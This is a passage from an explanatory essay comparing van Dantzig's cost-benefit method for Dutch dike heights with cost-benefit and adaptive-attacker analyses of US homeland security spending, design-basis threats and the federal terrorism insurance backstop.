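| $35 million | about 1 in 100 | – | $348,000 |
| $350 million | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 metre higher | $348,000 |
| $3.5 billion | about 1 in 10,000 | 2 metres higher | $348,000 |

At the best height, raising the dike by another centimetre costs $200,000. This reduces the expected annual loss by 2.3%, or $8,000, and saving $8,000 a year forever is worth exactly $200,000 at a 4% discount rate. Raising the dike by a whole metre would make the land behind it ten times safer, but it would cost $20 million and prevent losses worth only about $8 million. Under the rule, the extra metre should not be built. The chance of a flood that overtops the dike, but that the extra metre would have stopped, is then about 0.9% a year, or about 24% over 30 years.

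Van Dantzig knew that most of his numbers were rough. Nobody could predict how fast the country's wealth would grow over the next centuries, and he found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at an arbitrary moment. But errors in these numbers have little effect on the best height for a dike. In the example, doubling the loss or halving the discount rate halves the best annual chance of flooding, which takes 30 centimetres of extra dike. When van Dantzig set all his doubtful figures at their pessimistic limits, the best height rose from the 6 metres he thought reasonable to 6.73 metres.

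He found human lives harder to value. He considered doubling the material loss to account for them, which comes to roughly a million guilders per death on the 1953 figures. He thought this was far more than the state could accept as a general norm, but any sum it could accept would have added barely any height to the dikes. He also saw that past spending was a poor guide, because governments spend freely on dangers that capture the public imagination and refuse small sums that would save many more people elsewhere.

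He also thought that a country would rather spend a million guilders on a dike than lose a million in a flood, because a flood also brings disorder, disease and shock, and might come during a war. He proposed multiplying *V* by a factor that covered loss of life and disruption. He said that mathematicians and economists could not determine this factor and that the responsible authorities would have to choose it. Even a factor of ten would add only a metre to the height of the dike in the example.

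### The standards the Dutch chose

TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, applies the rule to the Delta Commission's figures for South Holland. A flood there would have cost 24.2 billion guilders, and each metre of dike 40.1 million. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the best dike height was 5.83 metres, with an annual chance of flooding of about 1 in 125,000.

The Netherlands adopted 1 in 10,000 instead. On the same figures, that level required a dike about 5 metres high, which cost some 33 million guilders less to build but left about 150 million guilders more in discounted flood losses. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the Commission considered the cost-benefit figures very uncertain. It assumed that the dikes would have reserve strength and that a flood would not destroy everything behind them.

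The dikes mostly lacked that spare strength. The ground in or under a dike can give way before the water reaches the top. TU Delft reports that many river dikes designed for the 1-in-1,250 water level had an annual chance of failing nearer 1 in 100. Cost-benefit analysis had recommended more protection than the country chose, so the method does not always favour spending less.

The economist Carel Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, also concluded that the level for this region was too low. He called van Dantzig's full solution, which allowed for economic growth, "incomplete and wrong", because it returned the dike to the same annual chance of flooding after every rebuilding. A flood does more damage as people build more behind the dike. Eijgenraam showed that the country should instead keep the expected annual loss within fixed bounds, which means making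 floods rarer as wealth grows. If the property behind the first dike in the table doubles in value, the best annual chance falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Since every round of work has a large starting cost, raising a dike by a lot every few decades is cheaper than raising it a little every year.

Since 2017 Dutch law has limited the annual chance of a flood, rather than specifying the water level a dike must hold. The Act that made the change, *Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet* (Staatsblad, 2016), starts from the principle that nobody's chance of dying in a flood should exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. Where a flood would kill one in every hundred people, its annual chance may therefore be no higher than 1 in 1,000. The government's Delta Programme, in *What are the consequences of the new policy relating to flood risk*, calls this a base level of protection. Places where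 a flood would kill many people or do great economic damage get stricter standards.

The main defences are about 3,500 kilometres long, and the law divides them into 237 stretches, each with its own standard. IJburg, a district on new islands in Amsterdam, has a limit of 1 in 100. All stretches must comply by 2050, according to the explanatory note in *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerp van een algemene maatregel van bestuur* (Staatscourant, 2025). Dike managers must reassess each stretch at least every twelve years, under IPLO's official guidance, *Kader zorgplicht primaire keringen* (2024).

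The same decree removed the dike at Kessel, in the province of Limburg, from the national system. Residents and local authorities had unanimously asked for this because strengthening the dike would have disrupted the area too much. The government expected no deaths there, and the water would be too shallow to cause enough damage to justify the cost of the work. The decree also tightened the standard for a storm barrier on the Hollandse IJssel river, which may now fail to close only once in 1,500 times instead of once in 200. Making the barrier more reliable costs much less than raising the dikes behind it. Both changes took effect on 1 January 2026 (Staatsblad, 2025).

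### The same test for homeland security

John Mueller, the political scientist who compared terrorism with lightning and deer, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, calculated that American security spending would have to stop 167 attacks a year that each cost $1 billion. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, published in 2011, they complained that officials considered how bad an attack would be but hardly ever how likely it was. The Department of Homeland Security often scored possible targets out of 100, with up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for likelihood. Because the points were added, a target that nobody would ever attack could still score 80. Van Dantzig's rule multiplies the loss from a flood by its probability, so a flood that cannot happen has an expected loss of zero.

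Mueller and Stewart multiply too. For them, the yearly benefit of a security measure is the number of successful attacks expected each year without it, times the loss from each attack, times the share of the risk that the measure removes. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the break-even point, the number of attacks at which the measure just pays for itself:

attacks a year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

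They estimated that American governments spent $75 billion more on domestic security in 2009 than in 2001, and used this figure as the cost. The increase consisted of $50 billion in federal homeland security spending, $15 billion in intelligence spending and $10 billion in state and local spending. They left out private security, the time passengers lose in airport queues, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

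They guessed the share of risk removed, and meant the guess to be generous. They assumed that the measures in place before September 11, together with a more watchful public, had removed half the risk, and that the new spending had removed another 45%. Passengers and crew stopped the bombers on two airliners, in 2001 and 2009, and a street vendor reported the car bomb in Times Square in 2010. Michael Sheehan, a former counterterrorism chief in the New York police, thought the big budget increases had added little to security.

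If each attack causes $100 million in losses, the calculation is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart say the new spending would have to stop or protect against all 1,667. But if the spending removes 45% of the risk, it prevents 45% of the attacks, or 750, which would have caused $75 billion in losses. The last column below shows the same adjustment for larger attacks.

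| Loss from each attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed without the new spending | Attacks the new spending would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | High estimate for a small successful attack | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $1 billion | – | 167 a year | 75 a year |
| $5 billion | Upper limit for the London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | 5 in 6 years | 3 in 8 years |
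| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion in central New York | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 67 years |

Each row of the table treats all attacks as the same size, but a country faces small and large ones together, and their expected losses add up. The table can therefore be replaced by a single break-even figure. The $75 billion in annual spending pays for itself if terrorism would otherwise cost the country at least $75 billion ÷ 0.45, or about $167 billion, in an average year. Suppose that without the spending there would be an attack like London's every year, one like September 11 every ten years and a nuclear explosion every century. The expected annual loss would be $5 billion + $20 billion + $50 billion, or $75 billion. Removing 45% of that would save $34 billion a year, less than half of what the spending costs.

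Mueller and Stewart say that some security measures may be worth the money and that officials should test each one separately. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had called a cost-benefit study of full-body scanners important before the department began installing them at airports in 2010, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart could find no sign of such a study.

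Stewart still held this view in *Risk-based thinking for extreme events* (2023), where he compares terrorism with climate change and finds the same mistakes in debates about both, such as planning for the worst case without asking how likely it is. He estimates that American counterterrorism costs 5 to 75 times its benefits. Air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, cost over $1 billion a year, and he estimates that they return about five cents in benefits for every dollar spent. He calculates that cutting the marshals by three quarters, doubling the number of armed pilots and adding a second barrier to cockpit doors would reduce the risk further and save over $700 million a year.

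Stewart does support protection when it is cheap. In his Australian research, design changes that add a few thousand dollars to the cost of each new house reduce the risk of damage from cyclones and other extreme winds by 70 to 80%. The net benefit is billions of dollars.

### How much risk is acceptable

A second test is whether a danger is large enough to require action, with cost considered only afterwards. Stewart describes how Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sorts risks of death into three bands. Risks in the highest band are unacceptable and must be reduced except in extraordinary circumstances. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if reducing them is impractical or the cost would be grossly out of proportion. In the lowest band, further precautions are unlikely to be necessary unless they are cheap.

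Regulators set different limits on risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives limits for various fields, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million a year for the risk to one person. The Dutch flood limit of 1 in 100,000 is in the middle of that range. An American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack, 1 in 4 million, is below all of these limits, while the chance of dying in a car crash, about 1 in 9,500, is above them all.

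Mueller and Stewart used 1 in 100,000 as the start of the unacceptable range. They estimated that terrorist killings in the United States would have to rise 35-fold, to more than 3,000 a year, to reach it. By 2023 Stewart was citing 1 in a million as the generally accepted level of risk. Killings would have to rise only about 3.5-fold, to some 300 a year, to reach that level, and an additional September 11 every 14 years would be enough. But a risk just above 1 in a million is still far below the unacceptable range, so the cost of reducing it would matter.

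Protection can be worthwhile even when the risk of death is low. By Stewart's figures, an American's chance of dying in a hurricane is about 1 in 7 million a year, lower than the chance of dying in a terrorist attack. He still recommends stronger houses in cyclone-prone areas because they prevent a lot of property damage for little money.

A limit on each person's risk also does not account for how many people die at once. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a fatal fault that kills someone about once a century if the maker sells 1,000 cars, but 100 people a year if it sells 10 million. Each driver runs the same risk in both cases, yet the public may well accept the first outcome but not the second. Someone who thinks that 3,000 deaths in one morning are worse than 3,000 deaths spread over decades has a reason to want more protection than individual risk alone would justify, but still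 has to say how much more.

### Costs and threats that the sum may miss

Mueller and Stewart already count much of the harm beyond deaths and ruined buildings, which critics can argue is large. They put the cost of September 11 at $200 billion. Elsewhere they value 500 road deaths at $3.2 billion, or $6.4 million each, and at that rate the deaths on September 11 come to about $19 billion. Insured losses were $35 billion, so most of the $200 billion must be wider economic damage. They doubt that a second attack of the same size would shock the economy as badly.

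September 11 also led to wars, and Mueller and Stewart accept that an attack which set off another war like the one in Iraq could cost roughly as much as a nuclear explosion. They argue that a government worried about this should work on restraining its own response, which costs almost nothing. They think voters tolerate restraint, and cite Ronald Reagan, who withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them in 1983 and won re-election the next year. They also cite Spain and Britain, which responded mainly with police work to the train bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005. These cases are weak evidence of what American voters would accept after thousands of deaths at home, because all the attacks were much smaller than September 11 and the one in Lebanon was on soldiers abroad.

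Fear also causes harm. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that 2,300 more people died on American roads by the end of 2003 because fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening led them to drive instead. If visible security persuades frightened people to fly again, it saves some of those lives, and an analyst should count that as a benefit even if the security never stops an attack. However, airport delays also lead people to drive, which one study estimated causes 500 or more deaths a year.

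A harder objection to answer is that deterred attacks leave no evidence. Mueller and Stewart respond that, to hold the risk below their unacceptable level, the measures must be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year, equal to one September 11 or 18 bombings on the scale of Oklahoma City every year. They add that the toll would have been much lower even if every plot the authorities had exposed since 2001 had succeeded. The exposed plots are the ones that were not deterred, so this comparison does not rule out deterrence on that scale, but a defender of the spending has to argue for a specific and very large number of prevented deaths.

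The last objection concerns attacks larger than any on record. A $5 trillion explosion every 30 years would justify the whole $75 billion, and no one can establish from past attacks that the true interval is 300 years rather than 30. How far statistics can help with such rare, extreme events is disputed. Mueller and Stewart reply that people who fear a nuclear attack should spend the money on preventing one rather than on general protection. This is a good argument against concrete barriers outside office buildings but a weaker one against intelligence work, which might uncover either a nuclear plot or a small one.

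They also point to insurers, who risk their own money on their estimates. In 2009 the median yearly premium for terrorism insurance on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies an annual chance of about 1 in 30,000 that an attack would destroy it. But insurers returned to this market only after the federal government agreed to help cover their losses, so the premium may leave out part of the risk from the largest attacks.

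### What would reverse the result

If an attack like September 11 would happen every ten years without the new spending, then spending that is 45% effective saves $9 billion a year, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. Varying one input at a time shows how much each would have to change for the spending to break even.

| Input | Starting value | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without the spending | 1 in 10 years | 5 in 6 years |
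| Loss from each attack | $200 billion | $1.67 trillion |
| Yearly cost | $75 billion | $9 billion |
| Share of risk removed | 45% | None: even 100% saves only $20 billion |

If only one input changes, the frequency or the loss would have to be more than eight times higher for the spending to break even, and even perfect security would not be worth the money. But the inputs multiply, so smaller errors in the same direction can have the same effect. The spending would also break even if such an attack came every five years, cost $417 billion and were 90% preventable. Those assumptions only about double the original frequency, loss and preventable share.

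For this reason the method is less reliable for security than for dikes. If van Dantzig's estimate of the loss was too low by a factor of eight, the dike in the example should be about 90 centimetres higher, which would add $18 million to its cost. In the homeland security calculation, an error of the same size determines whether spending $75 billion a year appears worthwhile.

Mueller and Stewart also applied the method to a different question from Van Dantzig's. He asked whether the next centimetre of dike was worth building, while they asked whether a whole decade's increase in spending had paid off. Governments usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first, so the first few billion dollars may have been well spent even if the whole $75 billion was not. To decide what to cut, an official needs figures for single measures, like Stewart's for the air marshals. He puts their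 benefit at five cents per dollar spent, so they would be worth their cost only if the danger they guard against were about 20 times greater than he estimates.

The share of risk removed is the input with the least evidence behind it. Mueller and Stewart assumed 45%, a figure they chose to favour the spending. Van Dantzig had decades of tide records to show how much safer each extra centimetre of dike made the land behind it. Nobody has a comparable record of how much safer each extra billion dollars makes a country, and some of the danger removed from one target may move to another.

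## The view that terrorism differs from floods because attackers choose

Some critics reject the comparison with floods because terrorism can involve adaptive attackers, who see the defences and choose their target or method accordingly. The chance of an attack on one building therefore depends partly on how well guarded other buildings are, whereas the annual chance of a flood in one valley does not depend on the levees in the next. Raising a levee does not make heavy rain more likely. High water may still spill over wherever the bank is lowest, but the river does not choose that spot in response to the higher bank elsewhere.

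Because attackers choose, the value of protecting a target depends on what they would attack instead. Van Dantzig could count all the flooding a higher dike kept out as its benefit. But if guards at one building lead an attacker to choose another, the guards prevent only the difference between the losses at the two buildings. This shift of attacks from a protected target or method to a less protected one is called displacement.

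### Two sites and one budget

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) describes how a planner should divide a limited budget among several sites, first when the danger comes from chance and then when it comes from an opponent. A small example shows why the answers differ.

Suppose that a successful strike would cause a loss of 100 at one site and 60 at another, and that every strike on an unprotected site succeeds. The planner has 0.6 units of protection, and each 0.1 unit placed at a site lowers a strike's chance of success there by 10 percentage points. A strike on a site with all 0.6 units therefore succeeds 40% of the time.

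If a natural disaster is equally likely to hit one site or the other, a unit of protection reduces the expected loss by ½ × 100 = 50 at the first site and ½ × 60 = 30 at the second. All the protection should therefore go to the first site, which leaves an expected loss of ½ × 40 + ½ × 60 = 50.

An attacker who saw this arrangement would expect to do 40 of damage at the first site and 60 at the second, and would hit the second. The planner can do better by moving protection there until neither site is the more tempting. If the first site gets *x* units, that happens when

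100(1 − *x*) = 60(1 − (0.6 − *x*))

The solution is *x* = 0.475, which leaves 0.125 for the second site and an expected loss of 52.5 at either.

| Protection at the first and second site | Expected loss if nature strikes at random | Expected loss if an attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 |
| 0.6 and 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.475 and 0.125 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.375 and 0.225 (in proportion to the possible loss) | 54.5 | 62.5 |
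| 0.3 and 0.3 | 56 | 70 |

Golany and colleagues found that the same pattern holds in general. A planner facing chance events should concentrate protection on the sites where it has the most effect, while one facing an attacker should spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion, which in the example does worse than both plans against either kind of danger.

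The two policies differ only when the budget exceeds 0.4 units. At or below that amount, the first site remains the worst place for a strike even if it gets all the protection, so a planner should spend the whole budget there whether the threat is natural or an attacker.

Many real dangers, such as disease outbreaks, can arise naturally or from an attack. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, by the political scientist Robert Powell (2007), analyses four settings, one of which combines strategic and non-strategic threats. In the two-site example, the 0.475 and 0.125 split is the better plan if an attacker causes more than a quarter of the strikes, but below that share the planner should leave the second site unprotected.

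The number of possible targets also matters when there is an attacker. Suppose there are ten sites worth 60 each instead of one. The first 0.4 units still reduce the loss from 100 to 60, but the remaining 0.2 must be spread across all eleven sites and reduce it only to 58.9. By contrast, the amount a levee saves its town doesn't depend on how many other towns there are.

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, also let the attacker choose how much effort to make. In one of their examples, an attacker who uses effort *a* against a target with protection *d* succeeds with probability *a* ÷ [10(*a* + *d* + 1)]. If success is worth 500 units of effort to the attacker, the attacker's best level of effort rises as protection increases, then falls.

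| Protection | Attacker's best effort | Chance of damage | Chance of damage if effort had stayed at 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 11.3 | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 8.4 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 40 | 4.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

Attackers respond to protection, whereas the sea does not respond to a dike. Moderate protection reduces the risk less than a planner who assumed a fixed threat would expect, because the attacker tries harder and offsets part of it. At high levels, protection works better than that planner would expect because the attacker gives up.

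In another of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a planner with a single site spends one unit protecting it from terrorism and nothing protecting it from natural disasters. When they add a second site that the attacker values 30 times as much, the attacker ignores the first site. The planner then spends 0.4 units protecting the first site from natural disasters and 0.5 units protecting the second from terrorism. They concluded that attackers' ability to switch targets makes it less worthwhile to strengthen large numbers of them, and so makes protection from natural disasters relatively more attractive. They thought the Department of Homeland Security's strong emphasis on terrorism may have been a mistake, but they exempted intelligence and border security from this criticism. They offered the model for its general lessons because its inputs are hard to estimate.

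Their model also assumes that each side knows how vulnerable every site is. A defender then gains by publicising its defences, because the attacker avoids the defended sites. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell 2007) considers a defender who knows about a weakness that the attacker does not. Spending more on the weak site reduces the damage an attack there would do, but may also reveal the weakness to the attacker. Flood planners do not face this dilemma, because FEMA can publish a map of low-lying streets without making them more likely to flood.

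### Evidence that attacks move

The best-known test of displacement is Walter Enders and Todd Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). They divided quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 by type. In their statistical model, the number of attacks of each type depended on earlier numbers of every type, and they looked for a lasting change when a new policy began. After American airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Strengthening embassies had a similar result, with fewer attacks on the buildings but more killings of diplomats elsewhere. RANE's *The Struggle to Harden Soft Targets* (2016) also reports, without giving counts, that attackers looked elsewhere as security improved at American diplomatic posts in the Middle East.

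The airport result is hard to interpret because in February 1973, a month after the detectors arrived, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been forcing planes to fly to Havana. Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, tried to separate the causes using 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003. They found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely, and that fewer hijackers headed for Cuba once it made hijacking a crime. But when they split the attempts by motive, they found that the policies had reduced hijackings by people who were not terrorists and had no significant effect on those by terrorists. This suggests that many terrorists kept targeting aircraft, which fits poorly with the idea that detectors drove them to other targets.

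Few other studies can settle the matter. Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism for *Are Counter-Terrorism Strategies Effective?* and found only seven evaluations that were at least moderately rigorous.

Criminologists have much more evidence about ordinary crime. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras, which included 574 checks for side effects. Crime had moved in 26% of these checks, and in 27% it had also fallen in places or forms that the measure did not cover. In 13 studies that allowed a full comparison, the crime that moved to nearby areas tended to be less than the crime prevented. But a group that spends months planning an attack is probably more willing to look for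 another target than burglars and car thieves, who often act on an easy opportunity.

Even complete displacement would not make protection useless. In the two-site example, putting all the protection at the first site sends every attack to the second, but the loss still falls from 100 to 60. A planner who counts the 60 saved at the first site overstates the benefit, because the country has saved only 40. For the same reason, displacement within the country is less of a problem for Mueller and Stewart's break-even calculations, which cover all domestic security spending, than for a similar calculation for one building.

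Attackers' choices also affect what a period without attacks implies about future risk. The flood formula treats a river's chance of flooding as the same however long ago the last flood came. Berrebi and Lakdawalla (2007), in *How Does Terrorism Risk Vary Across Space and Time?*, mapped terrorist attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004 and measured the time between attacks in each place. A long period without an attack indicated a lower risk in most localities, but a higher risk in important places such as regional and national capitals.

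### The dispute over probabilities

The Department of Homeland Security adopted a formula for terrorism much like the one that flood planners use:

risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × loss if it succeeds

In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, examined this practice in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*. The committee accepted the department's methods for natural disasters. It judged that none of the department's other methods was yet good enough to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable. It also objected to multiplying the three factors as though they were independent. An attacker prefers places where success is likely and the damage would be great, so changing either the chance of success or the damage can change the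 chance of attack. In the two-site example, an analyst who gave each site a 50% chance of attack and put all the protection at the first would report a risk of 50, but the actual risk would be 60 because the attacker would choose where to strike.

Barry Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that every probability depends on what the person stating it knows, and saw "no fundamental difference" between probabilities for storms, machines and terrorists. They considered expected loss a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. A department dividing a budget has to treat some attacks as more likely than others, and if it makes its estimates explicit, other people can at least check them.

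Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that estimating the likelihood of an attack can change that likelihood. A hydrologist's estimate has no such effect on a river. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because the country may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably would not work. The attack ranked third then becomes the most likely. A different attacker might choose whichever attack the experts ranked highest, so that even a random ranking would prove correct.

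Keeping the estimates secret does not fully solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender does not know. Brown and Cox imagine two attack plans, A with a 30% chance of working and B with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can prepare heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. An attacker with no further information picks B. Preparing heavily against B then leaves 60,000 expected deaths, half as many as preparing lightly against both.

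Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. Six times in ten it will, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A. Preparing only against B now leaves 180,000 expected deaths, 60,000 from B and 120,000 from A, while preparing lightly against both leaves 144,000. Preparing lightly against both is now the better defence, even though each of the attacker's plans is as likely to work as before.

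Even a long record of past attacks can mislead. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, the defender knows the results of more than 2,000 attacks, but only the attackers know which ones were carried out by their elite members.

| Attackers | Success with method A | Success with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
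| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The defender sees only the first row and strengthens the defences against A. But each group does about twice as well with B, and A looks more dangerous only because the elite have mostly used it, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. If the new defences push both groups towards B, their success rate goes up. The paradox could also occur in flood records, but there the hidden groups would not respond to the new defences.

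*Acts of Nature and Potential Acts of Terrorists*, an article in a water engineering journal, takes the objection further. It argues that if nobody can list every act terrorists might commit, nobody can assign probabilities even to the acts on the list. This seems too strong. An analyst can set aside some probability for "something else", as insurers do for causes of loss they have not thought of, although that share will be a guess.

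Brown and Cox's examples are hypothetical, so they show that probabilities can mislead, but not how often. Brown and Cox also point to research on expert forecasts, in which experts did slightly worse than random guessing at predicting the actions of other countries and political leaders. Their own solution still uses probabilities, because they had to know that B worked six times in ten to find that preparing against both plans was better. They accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but object to giving a single number for the chance of attack without doing so. When the defender does not know what the attacker might learn, they recommend choosing the plan whose worst result, across all the probabilities that remain possible, is least bad. The 0.475 and 0.125 split is such a plan. Its expected loss is 52.5 whatever the odds between the two sites, so a planner can choose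 it without estimating them.

### Limits on what attackers can do

Defenders of the flood comparison can reply that real attackers are less adaptable than the ones in these models, because they have limited money, skill and time and do not know every building's weaknesses. They also have habits. Berrebi and Lakdawalla found that attackers in Israel were more likely to hit places that were easy to reach from their home bases and from international borders, close to seats of government, and in more heavily Jewish areas. Attackers chose these targets, but an analyst can use the pattern in their choices much as a hydrologist uses the shape of a valley.

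Some measures also work even if attackers switch targets. In another of Powell's four settings, the defender can spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites at once if they succeed. In the two-site example, a general measure that stopped 47.5% of attacks, wherever they were aimed, would hold the loss to 52.5, the same as the best division of the 0.6 units. If the country had a hundred more sites worth 60 each, the general measure would still hold the loss to 52.5, while local protection would be spread so thinly that it would achieve little beyond protecting the first site.

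Other measures help after both attacks and natural disasters. Burn units, backup power and practised evacuations are useful whether a fire started by accident or on purpose. Planners call this all-hazards protection. In *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) model a choice between protecting against terrorism, against natural disasters, or against both. The objection that attackers adapt is much weaker for all-hazards spending, because natural disasters can justify part of the cost and attackers gain less from changing their plans.

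Insurers have to estimate the risk of terrorism numerically to sell cover for it. Gordon Woo, a mathematician who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, describes how probabilistic methods spread from nuclear plants to chemical works, oil and gas, and transport from the 1970s on, and reached insurers in the late 1980s. His models of terrorism treat the frequency of successful attacks as the outcome of a contest between plotters and the security services, so a modeller can count foiled plots as well as successful attacks. Such an estimate can help insurers price thousands of policies even if it cannot identify the next target. But it holds only while both sides behave roughly as they have, and insurers update their terrorism models when the threat changes. The frequency of attacks is a separate question from whether the sizes of past attacks follow a stable statistical pattern.

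### The design-basis threat

Engineers who protect buildings from attack still need something to design for. At American nuclear plants and federal buildings, they use a design-basis threat, an official description of the kind of attack that the defences must withstand. It serves the same purpose as the 100-year flood does for a house on a flood plain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the design-basis threat for power plants. The Interagency Security Committee, which President Clinton created after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, sets it for civilian federal buildings. The committee also sorts those buildings into five security levels based on factors such as size and importance.

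A design-basis threat has no return period, because nobody states the chance that a stronger attack will come in a given year. Officials choose it using intelligence about what attackers want and can do, and a judgement of what a defender can reasonably manage. It therefore resembles the probable maximum flood used for large dams more than the 1% flood. Like any design level, it leaves a residual risk from events that exceed it. Since 1967, the rules have excused nuclear plants from defending against an attack by a foreign state, on the grounds that this is the government's job.

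Choosing which attack to plan for involves compromise, as choosing the 1% flood did. After September 11, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the level of attack that nuclear plants had to be able to defend against. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the Commission had dropped some of its staff's proposals after the industry objected to them. The auditors thought this gave the impression that the Commission had based its decisions on what companies considered feasible to defend against, rather than on the threat.

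FEMA publishes the height of the base flood so that owners can build above it. By contrast, the details of the design-basis threat for nuclear plants are confidential, because an attacker who knew them could bring slightly more force than the plants are prepared for. However, plant owners do not have to wait decades to find out whether their defences work, because a 2005 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to test plants with mock attacks at least once every three years.

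### Terrorism insurance and the federal backstop

Before September 2001, commercial insurance in the United States covered terrorism, often because the policy did not exclude it. Hemenway (2026), in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, explains that insurers then withdrew because they had little historical data, the attacks were neither random nor accidental, and a single attack could produce a great many claims at once. By early 2002, most state regulators had let insurers exclude terrorism. Lenders would not finance large buildings without terrorism coverage, so construction risked stalling.

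Congress responded in late 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government pays part of their losses from an attack that the Treasury Secretary certifies as terrorism. Under the current terms, payments begin only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to a programme limit of $100 billion a year. An insurer with $500 million in premiums and $1.1 billion in claims would pay the first $100 million and 20% of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $300 million, and the government would pay the other $800 million.

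An insurer may refuse a risk because one event could bankrupt it, even if it knows how often such events happen. Hydrologists can estimate the frequency of floods fairly well, yet private insurers abandoned flood cover after 1927. The government's backstop for terrorism insurance therefore does not prove that nobody can predict terrorism, though it is often taken as proof. The government charges nothing for the backstop in advance and recovers money through surcharges after an attack, so it never has to state an annual chance. Insurers are willing to sell terrorism cover while the government carries the largest losses, which suggests that they trust their estimates for moderate attacks more than for the very worst.

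The Treasury has never certified an attack under the Act, so the programme has not paid out in its 24 years. A period of that length without a payout is weak evidence that the country does not need the programme. The record also depends on an official's decision, not just on events, because the Treasury did not certify some attacks, including the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

Brown and Cox think the backstop may make attacks more likely. They argue that by covering owners' losses, it gives owners less reason to make power lines, pipelines and other infrastructure harder to disrupt, and so leaves more attractive targets. The effect is plausible, but the backstop pays insurers, not owners, and owners still have to buy a policy. An insurer that bears the first part of every loss also has some reason to charge less for a well-protected building. Federal flood insurance is similarly criticised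 for encouraging people to live where rivers flood, but it doesn't make rivers flood more often.

The current federal terrorism insurance programme runs until 31 December 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 for its own bill to extend it (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). On 28 September the Senate passed a different version without opposition that would continue the programme until 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). By 5 December the House had not voted on the Senate's version, but its leaders had scheduled it for 8 December, among bills that need a two-thirds majority (Newsroom America, 2026, *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban*).

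## The view that the 100-year line serves even floods badly

Some flood specialists think the 100-year standard works badly even for floods, though people who want to plan for terrorism the way engineers plan for floods usually assume that it works. Roger Pielke Jr., who studies disasters and science policy, listed its faults in *Nine Fallacies of Floods* (1999). After floods hit Boulder, Colorado, in 2013, he wrote that the "100-year flood" was "in many important respects utterly wrong or misleading". In 2004 about 75 flood-plain managers and other experts met in Washington to discuss whether the 100-year, or 1%, standard was enough. The ASFPM Foundation, which hosted them, reported that nobody had seriously tried to evaluate the standard in some 35 years of using it for insurance and building rules.

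### One line for a gradual danger

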